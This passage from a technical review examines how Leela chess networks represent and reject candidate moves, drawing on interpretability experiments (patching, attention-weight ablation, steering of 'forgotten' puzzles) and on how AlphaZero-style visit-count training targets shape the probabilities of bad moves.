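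The cohesion figure is also surprisingly high for a network in which removing one of several redundant features makes little difference. It may partly reflect how features are defined. Only the 30 strongest stay active on a square, so a feature near the cutoff can lose all its activation after a small disturbance. A relative change can also be very large when the original activation was small.

An average coupling of 1.8% does not rule out a comparison, because a comparison could involve few features. Two sets of 100 features give up to 10,000 pairs, and the average would be 1.8% if 180 of those pairs had an effect of 100% and the rest had none. A few strong links near the end of the forward pass might be enough to compare two moves, and they would barely change the average.

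The sign of the effects also matters, because evidence that the network compares moves would come from links that weaken the rival move. By the definition of Eff, removing a feature that supports a later one gives a negative number, but the reported averages are positive, so Lin and colleagues must have reversed the sign or averaged absolute values. If they averaged signed values, links that strengthen the rival move and links that weaken it would partly cancel. If they averaged absolute values, both kinds would add to the average and could not be told apart. The 10% rule for drawing links is written without an absolute value, so the diagrams may also show only one of the two kinds.

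The 1.8% figure is for confident positions, where one move is so far ahead that comparing it with another would achieve little, so undecided positions are a better test of whether the network compares moves.

### What an internal comparison would look like

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network builds possible paths for the boxes piece by piece. Where two pieces conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The network therefore chooses between plans within its internal activations, before it produces an output.

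In BT4, the equivalent would be features of fxg7 that suppress features of the mate, Qxh7, more strongly when fxg7 looks better. Removing the fxg7 features would raise the activations of the Qxh7 features, and then the raw logit of Qxh7. The suppression would have to happen by the last attention step. Each move's features should also suppress the other's, or at least the stronger move's should suppress the weaker's.

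Lin and colleagues already have the tools for this test. They could list the strongest links between two pathways instead of averaging them, keep their signs, and check whether removing the source of a link changes the rival move's logit. The best positions to test would be undecided ones in which the two moves share neither a starting square nor a target square.

Failing to find a comparison between rival moves would be convincing only if the features covered most of the computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a substitute matches the output of one module) from replacement (whether the model still behaves like the original with all its substitutes in place). Lin and colleagues report only reconstruction. For language models, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports completeness scores of about 0.9, based on the fraction of influence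 that runs through features rather than unexplained error. Without such a score for BT4, we can't rule out a comparison in the unexplained part of the computation.

The statistics cover only the top two moves, so they leave out nearly all moves with a probability close to zero. Lin and colleagues also mostly avoided unlikely moves in the pathways, because noise interferes more with them. This is partly because a move with a probability of 0.5% can lose at most half a percentage point, even if everything in its favour is removed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes a similar problem. When an answer's probability was already close to zero, a measure based on probability missed components that lowered it further, while a measure based on logits still detected them. Pathways built from logits could therefore extend to a knight move with a probability of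 0.5% and show whether its low score depends on the piece that can trap the knight or only on the edge of the board.

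## Correct moves that the network finds and then rejects

When the network gets a puzzle wrong, it rejects the move whose continuation Lichess has annotated. Jenner and colleagues excluded these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them in which the network favours the correct move partway through the forward pass, and found that the network often still represents the continuation.

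In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked a more general question: whether networks build up their representations by gradual refinement or in some more complex way. They later revised and renamed the paper, and the new version concentrates on correct moves that the network finds and then rejects.

### A policy for every layer

The logit lens needs its adjustment for Leela because the network normalises (rescales) the residual stream itself, twice in every layer, whereas most recent language models normalise only a copy:

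$$h' = \operatorname{Norm}\left(\alpha h + \operatorname{Att}(h)\right), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \operatorname{Norm}\left(\alpha h' + \operatorname{FF}(h')\right)$$

Att is the attention step, FF is the feed-forward step, and α is a constant of about 2.34. When the lens sets Att and FF to zero, each later step reduces to Norm(αh), and α has no effect because normalisation removes overall scale.

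The lens gives 16 policies, one for the input and one after each of the 15 layers (0 to 14). The researchers had these policies play a tournament from 200 openings, with each pair playing both colours.

| Policy read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

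Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly at all from layer 5 to layer 10, and then very steeply. The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. Some of that may come from the lens, which presumably decodes late layers better than early ones.

The order of the moves also changes late. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On 10,000 positions from computer games, τ between an intermediate ranking and the final one is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12, and then rises sharply. Meanwhile, the spread of the probabilities hardly changes. So the top-ranked moves change from layer to layer, rather than one early favourite becoming more probable.

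The worked examples suggest another reason for the low agreement. In one solved puzzle, Black has 38 legal moves and wins with a knight sacrifice on g3. In the final output, 34 of the 38 have between 0.20% and 0.39%. After layer 13, the same 34 moves ranged from 0.18% to 14.66%. A queen check on g1 that gives the queen away for nothing ends at 0.28%, slightly above a quiet rook move at 0.24%. The bottom of the final ranking is therefore close to arbitrary, and no earlier ranking could agree with it well. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the comparison using only moves that reach the top five at some layer, with nearly the same result, but that doesn't remove the problem, because both the queen check and the rook move had led at an earlier layer. (The effect may be smaller in quieter positions than in puzzles.)

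In such a position, a terrible move and a bad one get almost the same final probability. To find out whether the network evaluates these moves, researchers have to look at its activations.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. For their main dataset they applied filters much like those of Jenner's group. The small network must give the correct move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%, and the large network must give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones have been played. This last condition ensures that the large network can handle the rest of the line. Of about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, 8,648 were forgotten, while 23,601 passed the corresponding filters and were solved. Four other Leela networks of different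 sizes and generations also forget puzzles, but the causal experiments below all use the large network.

In the paper's main example, Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the 3rd move.

| Move | After layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Stockfish, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (correct) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | mate |
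| Qxh2+ | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | −8.7 |
| Qxg3+ | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% | −8.5 |
| Qc8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% | −4.9 |
| Qd7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | −4.9 |

Layer 0 already favours the correct move, but it also favours other queen captures, most of which lose the queen. By layer 12 the network has separated the correct capture from the losing ones. The last two layers then raise the probability of quiet queen moves. The final output still gives the mating capture about 30 times the probability of either losing capture in the table, so whatever demoted it did not erase the distinction between good and bad queen sacrifices.

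This example is more dramatic than most. Across the 8,648 puzzles, the median probability of the correct move falls from 26.2% after layer 13 to 15.9% in the final output. The correct move often remains a serious candidate, so "forgotten" is a strong word for it.

In the forgotten dataset, 76.9% of the correct moves are checks, 77.9% are captures, and 87.3% of the lines involve a sacrifice. The network prefers a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Filtering for difficulty itself selects for sacrifices, but the pattern also appears in a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

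### The continuation of the rejected move

The researchers repeated the three look-ahead tests of Jenner's group on the forgotten puzzles, but had to change the filter used for patching. The original filter requires a corrupted position to push the correct move's probability below 10%, which makes little sense when that probability is often near 10% already. The new filter only required the corrupted position to lower the move's log odds by at least 1. The researchers also removed puzzles in which the important squares overlap, which left 5,597.

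Patching the target square of the 3rd move (or of a later move in the line, if that has a larger effect) lowers the log odds of the correct first move much more than patching other squares does. The effect is strongest in the middle and late layers and fades after layer 11, as in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles, patching the 3rd move's square has a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares.

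The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the move's lower starting probability. The new filter probably contributes too. In a typical solved puzzle, the move starts at 79.5%, and a corruption has to cut its log odds by about 3.6 to bring it below 10%, so the patches have a larger drop to transfer.

Head L12H12 also works much as before. When the researchers set to zero the single weight that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this one weight had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example above, removing it lowers Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%. The final score of this rejected move therefore depends on information from a square that matters only for its continuation.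 Two other heads that Cruz had identified, L12H17 and L13H3, show a similar pattern, while two more, L11H13 and L11H10, have no visible effect.

In the forgotten set, probes can predict the 3rd move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The probes receive the target square of the correct first move, which the network doesn't play in the forgotten set. Part of the gap may reflect harder puzzles rather than weaker look-ahead, because probes on a network with random parameters also do worse on this set. The forgotten set is also much smaller, so the probes may have had less training data.

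Together, these tests counter the argument for leaving out failed puzzles. The network can represent the correct line and use it to score the first move, yet still score another move higher. This is the best evidence so far that when the network rejects a move, it hasn't necessarily ignored the move's continuation.

### A late preference for safe play

If the network represents the continuation, something other than a failure to find it must cause the rejection. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have demoted it. That step processes each square separately, so it can't bring in a refutation from elsewhere on the board or compare the squares of two rival moves.

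Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe moves in general. To measure this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, for properties such as king safety and threats. For a property c, they computed how much each legal move m changes it, and averaged these changes using the probabilities π that the policy of layer ℓ gives to the moves:

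$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(\text{after } m) - c(\text{before})\right]$$

Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn, and 40% to one that worsens it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. By this measure, on 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

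One of the forgotten puzzles fits this account especially well. A rook sacrifice wins, and it has the highest probability, at least 61%, from layer 4 to layer 13. The final output ranks it third at 12.1%, behind two other rook moves that only keep the position roughly equal, according to Stockfish.

To test the cause, the researchers steered the network. They computed the direction v in which a small change to the activations of a layer most increases the final policy's preference for a property, averaged over ordinary positions and all 64 squares. Then they added a multiple of it to the vector on every square:

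$$h' = h + \alpha \, n \, \hat{v}$$

Here n is the average length of the vectors in that layer, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and α (unrelated to the constant in the normalisation) sets the strength. A negative α lowers the preference. The best setting reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 after layer 13. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten dataset, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting.

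This figure can only reflect gains, because the network had failed every puzzle in that set. With the same setting, the network solved 519 additional puzzles in the general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. To guard against a lucky choice of strength, Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength on a random half of these puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4% on average. The threat directions also did substantially better than 50 random directions put through the same procedure. Reducing the influence of the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers, where the solve rate reached 90.9%.

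However, steering also solves puzzles that no layer of the network had solved. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. These percentages imply about 240 puzzles of the first kind and 280 of the second. Puzzles reward aggression, so a push towards aggressive play should help in many of them, whether or not a preference for safe play had suppressed the answer.

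The researchers also tested whether their directions only mark checks, captures and sacrifices. Properties that identify these move types more accurately tend to steer better, with correlations of around 0.4. But the properties for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the enemy king steer better than this relation predicts. Another result supports the idea that the override happens late. Steering as early as layer 2 works nearly as well, yet in the forgotten puzzles it recovers, the correct move's probability hardly changes until the end, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arises in the final layer.

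The steering result is evidence about rejected moves even if "safety" is the wrong name for the added vector. The vector is the same in every position and on every square, so it contains no information about which sacrifice works. If adding it makes the network choose the correct sacrifice in most forgotten puzzles, the activations after layer 13, with only one layer left, must already contain much of the information that distinguishes that move from the other aggressive moves.

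It is less clear what the preference consists of. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how the network implements it. The Stockfish terms also cover only one move ahead and may not match the network's features. Still, the final layer helps overall, raising playing strength by about 600 points. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are presumably bad, so a late bias against them would usually be right.

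### Why the value head does not settle the matter

The value head rates the position after the correct move as better in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but it evaluates each position in a separate pass, after the move has been played. Sandmann and colleagues therefore also ran the value head on the puzzle positions themselves.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
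| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the pass where the policy head rejects the winning move, the value head does not rate the position as winning either. In the f1 example, it gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing before the move, but a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen takes on f1.

The researchers then tested whether the value head's estimate for a position takes the rejected move into account. If the network played according to its own probabilities, the value of the position should equal the average value after each move, weighted by those probabilities. In the forgotten puzzles, that average is a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has a mean probability of 16.9% and, according to the value head, a 75.7% chance of winning.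 The direct estimate would probably be much lower if it ignored that move.

The match may hold only on average, though. In the f1 example, the correct move alone should contribute 5.8% × 99.8%, or 5.8 points, but the direct estimate is 1.4%. The same thing happens in all five of the other forgotten puzzles that the paper works through. The correct move's share alone is between 1.6 and 6 times the direct estimate. These six examples are not a random sample, and they may well be positions where every other move loses. But they suggest that the single pass often underweights a winning move in the value of the position, even when the policy head still gives that move a substantial probability.

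This fits the distinction between representing a continuation and valuing it. A cleaner test would cut the L12H12 weight in forgotten puzzles and measure the network's estimated chance of winning. If that estimate fell, the continuation of a rejected move would be contributing to the value of the position.

### What the training target and the search would have chosen

The network's rejection of these sacrifices is an error by the standard of its own training. Leela's policy head is trained to match the share of visits that a tree search gives each move, not to solve puzzles, so rejecting the sacrifices would be correct if the search also undervalued them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings of the training run. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the correct move had the most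 visits in 99.4% of those puzzles.

By the same standard, the policy after layer 13 is closer to the target than the final policy in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, so stopping one layer early would have been better there. This is true of only 7.3% of the solved puzzles. The forgotten positions most likely never came up in training, so the network had to rely on what it had learned from other positions, where caution is usually better.

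With enough search, the engine also overcomes the bias when it plays. The table compares the normal engine with a version whose policy head takes the vectors after layer 13 as input, while its other output heads still use the full network. A node is one position in the search tree, and with a single node the engine plays the policy's top move.

| Puzzles solved with | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
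|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten: final policy | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten: policy after layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved: final policy | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved: policy after layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% in the first column follow from the definitions of the two datasets. A search of eight nodes is enough to solve more than half of the forgotten puzzles, mainly because the search plays the correct move and the value head can then evaluate the resulting position as winning. The network alone doesn't use that evaluation when it chooses a move.

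### Checks, captures and lucky layers

A sceptic could argue that the intermediate layers never found the correct moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and early layers rank captures and checks highly whether or not they are correct. In the f1 example, the correct move already ranks first after layer 0, when the squares have exchanged information only once, which is too early for the network to have calculated the mate.

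The network also has many layers, so one of them may rank the correct move first by luck. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g3, eight different moves rank first at some layer. If that is typical, an aggressive move has a fair chance of ranking first at some layer even if the network has computed nothing about it. Meeting the definition of a forgotten puzzle is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the network worked out the correct move.

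The best answer comes from a test at one fixed layer. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move leads after layer 13. They cut connections from the third move's square to the first move's square and checked whether the correct move lost its lead at that layer.

| Cut | Correct move loses the lead | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
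|---|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The control rates are above zero because the correct move often leads only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%. But neither chance nor a general tendency to favor checks explains why these weights matter so much more than the others. Requiring patching to indicate look-ahead could have biased the sample, so the researchers also dropped that condition. Among all 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move led after layer 13, cutting both weights removed it from the lead in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control.

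This leaves many puzzles in which the correct move keeps its lead without the two connections. The information may take other routes, so Sandmann and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. In many of these puzzles, though, the move may instead lead just because it is a check. The paper's claim that the network "computes the correct tactical solution" is therefore well supported for a substantial minority of forgotten puzzles and plausible for more, but the experiments don't establish it for all 8,648.

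### Correct moves and blunders

Every rejected move in this dataset is objectively the best move on the board, and the network gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the line has begun. If the network represents a continuation for any rejected moves, one would expect it to do so for these. Most other rejected moves are bad, and the network might represent a refutation of them rather than a win, but none of these tests checks for refutations.

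Some bad moves do rise and then fall in the layer-by-layer policies. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g3, the queen check on g1 leads after layer 9 with 49.0% and ends at 0.28%. The late layers may represent that White can take the queen, but a general penalty on moves that put the queen where it can be captured would have the same effect. Such a penalty can't apply to all sacrifices, because the same layers raise the knight sacrifice from 19.0% to 87.5%. One way the layers could distinguish between the two moves is by representing only what makes the knight sacrifice work.

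Cruz's experiments did not include patching from a position where the mistake works, and blunders of this kind would be well suited to that test. An engine such as Stockfish could supply the refutation of any move that ranks first at an intermediate layer and then drops sharply.

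## What training teaches about moves that are not played

The training procedure is also evidence about whether a network evaluates blunders, even where nobody has looked for a refutation in its activations. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. A network that works out how bad a bad move is will do better in training if the loss depends on this. But if the loss is the same whether a move loses a pawn or the queen, training does little to teach the difference, and low probabilities are a poor guide to value.

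### From visits to a training target

Leela's networks learn from games that the engine plays against itself. Before each move of such a game, the tree search described earlier, guided by a Leela network, repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of value and bonus:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here n(a) is the number of visits to move a, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and P(a) is the prior for move a, meaning the network's probability for it before the search.

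When the search ends, each move's share of the visits, n(a)/N, becomes its target π̂(a). Training then lowers the cross-entropy between these targets and the network's own probabilities p(a):

$$L = -\sum_a \hat{\pi}(a) \log p(a)$$

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. Its slope with respect to a move's logit is p(a) − π̂(a), the network's probability for the move minus its visit share, so training lowers the logit when the probability is above the share and raises it when the probability is below.

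Two details of Leela's self-play affect how often it tries unlikely moves. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the search adds random noise to the root moves' priors, so it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise skip. It also stops once further searching barely changes each move's share of visits, which presumably leaves more moves untried in positions with one obvious choice. The size of these searches varies between training runs. The 191-million-parameter network of Monroe and colleagues learned from games in which another transformer searched 600 nodes per move. The examples below use 600 visits as a typical figure.

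### A compromise between value and prior

A visit share is not a value, but it does depend on one. Each visit lowers the bonus of the move that receives it, so in a long search the sums of the moves that still get visits stay close to a common level, α. Setting the formula above equal to α and solving for the number of visits gives

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

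where |A| is the number of legal moves and α takes whatever value makes the shares sum to 1. (This version counts one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that these shares are the exact solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_y \left[\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{y(a)}\right]$$

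The first term favours distributions y that put their probability on high-value moves. The second penalises departures from the prior, with weight λ. AlphaZero's designers wrote their selection rule by hand, without this problem in mind, but the distribution of visits it produces approaches the solution as the search goes on.

Suppose two moves have priors of 50% each and values of 0.2 and 0, and λ is 0.1. The shares must satisfy

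$$\frac{0.05}{\alpha - 0.2} + \frac{0.05}{\alpha} = 1$$

which gives α = 0.262 and targets of 80.9% and 19.1%. With c = 2, this corresponds to about 400 visits. After 10,000 visits λ is down to 0.02, and the same two values give 95.2% and 4.8%. The worse move's target has fallen by three quarters although its value hasn't changed, so a probability can't be converted into a value without knowing how long the search ran.

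Converting it also requires knowing the prior. The next example again uses λ = 0.1, with values from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Prior | Value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 75% | 0.2 | 96.3% |
| Tempting capture that loses | 20% | −0.8 | 1.9% |
| Odd-looking quiet move that keeps the balance | 5% | 0 | 1.8% |

The losing capture gets a slightly higher target than the sound quiet move because its prior was four times as high. Anyone who had both the prior and the target could recover the values, but the trained network outputs only one number per move.

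Repeated training should reduce this mixing, at least in theory. Suppose that each new network matches its targets exactly and then supplies the priors for the next search. Once the best move has nearly all the probability, each round multiplies the probability of a move worse by d by about λ/(λ + d). With λ = 0.1, this factor is a third for a move worse by 0.2 and an eleventh for a move worse by 1. If both start at 5%, three rounds reduce the first to 0.19% and the second to 0.004%. Worse moves lose probability faster, so the final order would reflect value.

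Real searches can't make this distinction for long, because visits come in whole numbers. In a search of 600 visits, the smallest nonzero share is 0.17%. Grill and colleagues prove that if the ideal shares stay fixed during the search, each actual share is within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of its ideal. With 30 legal moves and 600 visits, that bound is 4.6 percentage points, many times the probability of a typical rejected move, so the theory doesn't help at this scale.

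### Moves that the search never tries

The stand-in value with which the search starts an unvisited move is the same for all unvisited moves in a position, so which of them gets the first visit depends only on the priors. If the sum for the leading move is 0.3 above the stand-in and c is 2, a move with a prior P gets its first visit after about

$$N = \left(\frac{0.3}{2P}\right)^2$$

visits to the position. That is 900 for a prior of 0.5% and 90,000 for a prior of 0.05%. In a search of 600 visits, neither move gets one, and whether the move loses a pawn or the queen makes no difference.

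Both moves then have a target of exactly zero, so their terms drop out of the cross-entropy. The loss depends on the unvisited moves only through their combined probability, which is taken from the visited moves. If one unvisited move has 0.3% and another 0.1%, swapping the two leaves the loss unchanged. Training on that position, at least, doesn't teach the network to rank the pawn-losing move above the queen-losing one.

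A single visit does little to distinguish one unplayed move from another in the training target. Suppose two moves each have a prior of 0.5% and the search runs to 2,000 visits. Each move gets its first visit when the search reaches about 900. The second would come at about 3,600 for a move whose value is 0.3 below the leader's sum, and at about 48,000 for a move 1.1 below it. The search ends before either point, so both moves finish with one visit and the same target, 0.05%, even though the search found very different values for them.

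This also keeps low priors low. A move with a tiny prior gets no visits, so its training target is zero, and training on that target does not push the prior up in the next network. Grill and colleagues list this as one weakness of using visit shares as targets, because the shares improve on the prior only for moves that the search has tried at least once. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the prior limits what the search can find, and therefore what training can teach. In the forgotten puzzles the search did overcome the network's preference, but the correct move had a median prior of 15.9%, easily high enough for the search to visit it.

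### What other positions add

Trained networks may still rank their bad moves in a non-random order, because the same parameters handle every position, and a kind of move that gets no visits in one position may get some in another.

The noise in self-play could help a network learn which rejected moves are worse than others. Suppose it raises the priors of two bad moves to 5% in a search of 600 visits. With c = 2 and α at 0.07 above the best move's value, a move 0.3 worse than the best gets six visits, and a move 1.2 worse gets one. Over millions of positions, moves that lose a pawn would collect more visits than moves that lose the queen, and a network could learn the difference. The signal is weak, however, and not every program keeps it. KataGo, an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaZero's method, prunes its targets to keep the effects of exploration out of the policy.

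Noise might also explain why, in the earlier puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g3, 34 of the 38 legal moves have final probabilities between 0.20% and 0.39%. Training with targets of zero should have pushed them lower, but if random visits give every move a small average share, the network would do best by giving each move about that share. Within this group, the queen check that gives the queen away is not below the quiet rook move. That seems to count against the idea that noise teaches the network to rank rejected moves, but the rook move loses too, so the two may not differ much in value.

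Uncertainty is another source of low but non-zero probabilities. For example, a bishop sacrifice might work in one of every 200 positions that the network cannot distinguish. If the search gives the sacrifice all the visits where it works and none elsewhere, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.5% every time. That number measures how often such sacrifices succeed, not how much they lose when they fail, and the network can learn it without following any line of play. This is close to the recognition account, in which a move gets its score from the record of similar moves in training.

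### Targets that contain more about the other moves

Other methods train the network on more of what the search found. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts with an example in which AlphaZero's approach goes wrong. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and priors of 50%, 30% and 20%. A search with two visits that tries the most probable moves evaluates only the two worth 0 and picks one of them. Choosing a move at random according to the priors would have scored 0.2 on average.

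Part of their solution is to build the target from values instead of visits. Visited moves keep the values that the search found. Each unvisited move receives an estimate of the average value of the network's own play in the position, which makes it neither better nor worse than average. The target is then

$$\pi' = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\text{logits} + (50 + n_{\max}) \cdot Q_{\text{completed}}\right)$$

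where n_max is the number of visits to the most visited move. The table applies this to a small search of 16 visits. Values here run from 0 to 1, and the unvisited moves get a stand-in of 0.55.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Value | Target from visits | Target from completed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 60% | 10 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 97.6% |
| Good alternative | 25% | 4 | 0.55 | 25% | 2.0% |
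| Loses a pawn | 5% | 1 | 0.45 | 6.25% | 0.001% |
| Loses the queen | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 6.25% | under 10⁻¹³% |
| Unvisited | 3% | 0 | – | 0% | 0.24% |
| Unvisited | 2% | 0 | – | 0% | 0.16% |

Unlike the visit shares, the new target distinguishes the pawn-losing move from the queen-losing one. But a network would learn very little from this, because the targets for both moves are so close to zero that the difference barely affects the training loss. The unvisited moves no longer fall to zero, but because they share a stand-in value, their targets keep the 3:2 ratio of their priors even if one of those moves loses the queen.

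The unvisited moves also end up far above the two bad moves that the search did try. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that completed values can give unvisited moves a large share of the probability, which may be catastrophic in games where one move can lose at once. Its method keeps completed values in the improved policy but excludes unvisited moves when it chooses what to play and when it computes the value of the position. This precaution is sensible because an unvisited move's completed value is a placeholder for an evaluation that was never made.

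KataGo trains an additional output on softened visit shares, which are raised to a power below 1 and rescaled. With a power of 1/4, for example, shares of 95%, 4% and 1% become 56%, 26% and 18%. Confusing the second and third moves then adds much more to the training loss, so training rewards a correct order among the minor candidates. Unvisited moves still have a target of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Leela's ordinary policy target, as Sandmann and colleagues describe it, is the normalised visit counts without softening.

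The most direct remedy would be to add an output, usually called a critic, that estimates a value for each move. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares agents with and without a critic in chess and 9×9 Go, using both AlphaZero's original search and the Gumbel variant. A network with an accurate critic would evaluate its rejected moves by design. The Leela network in most of the experiments above has heads only for the policy, the value of the position and the number of moves left in the game, so it has no critic.

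Better training targets seem to improve playing strength mainly when the search is short. Grill and colleagues trained a scaled-down MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment, on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. With five search steps per decision, training on the exact solution instead of the visit shares accounted for most of a large improvement. With 50 steps, the same change made no noticeable difference. Danihelka and colleagues also report that AlphaZero works well when the search is long relative to the number of moves. Chess engines train under roughly those conditions, so ranking hopeless moves accurately probably adds little to their strength.

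### Measuring the order of bad moves

Common measures of a policy's quality reveal little about how it orders its low-ranked moves. Monroe and colleagues report policy accuracies between 56.6% and 58.5% for four small Leela-style networks on 1.4 million test positions. They add that the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100%, because self-play involves chance and some positions have several best moves. This kind of accuracy depends only on the preferred move, so a network could rank all its other moves in any order and get the same score. Puzzle scores have the same limitation. The rank correlations of Sandmann's group cover every legal move, but they compare intermediate layers with the final output, not with an engine's evaluations.

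A suitable test would be easy to run, because the "value" strategy that Monroe and colleagues tested already produces a value for every legal move, though it uses only the highest. One could take all those values, or Stockfish's instead, and compute their rank correlation with the policy's probabilities among moves the policy rates below 1%. The test should use positions where bad moves differ a lot in value, which rules out most puzzles in which every move but the solution loses.

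A high correlation would still need to be compared with a baseline. A rule that used only which piece moves and whether the opponent attacks its target square could rank many blunders correctly, since a queen on an attacked square is usually worse than a pawn on one. It would be more informative to measure how much better the network does than this rule, particularly on moves that fail only to a quiet reply or at the end of a longer line. If the network did no better, its low probabilities would be useless as values, though its activations could still contain more information than the policy head uses.

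### When evaluating a rival pays

Training corrects the network much more strongly on plausible moves. Suppose a network gives 40% to a sacrifice that receives only 2% of the visits. Training pushes the sacrifice's logit down with a strength of 0.38. For an unvisited move at 0.2%, the push is 0.002, or 190 times weaker. Any computation that helps the network detect that the sacrifice fails will therefore lower the loss considerably, while one that refutes the unvisited move will barely lower it.

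Training the value head also somewhat encourages the network to evaluate moves it rejects. The value head is trained to predict the result of the game. One good move is enough to make a position winning, but a position is lost only if every move fails, so detecting that the attractive defences don't work would help the network predict losses reliably. However, a material count will often do nearly as well, and self-play games seldom contain outright blunders, so the value head gets little training on the positions that follow them.

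Training thus makes it useful to evaluate the best move's serious rivals. But the loss depends only on the outputs, so if look-ahead and a learned exception to a pattern both lower the sacrifice's probability from 40% to 2%, the loss rewards them equally. The network could even leave the sacrifice's logit unchanged and, if the best move has the other 60%, get the same result by raising that move's logit by 3.5. It would then need no information about why the sacrifice fails.

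## Concept studies of AlphaZero and evidence from related chess networks

Training rewards a network for giving a failing sacrifice a low probability, regardless of how the network arrives at it. Other chess networks could therefore treat their rejected moves differently from the two Leela transformers that most of the evidence so far comes from. Researchers have also studied the internals of AlphaZero's own network and of two networks that imitate human players. Several of these experiments are relevant to rejected moves, although most were about something else. One measures moves with a probability of 2% or less.

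### Human concepts in AlphaZero

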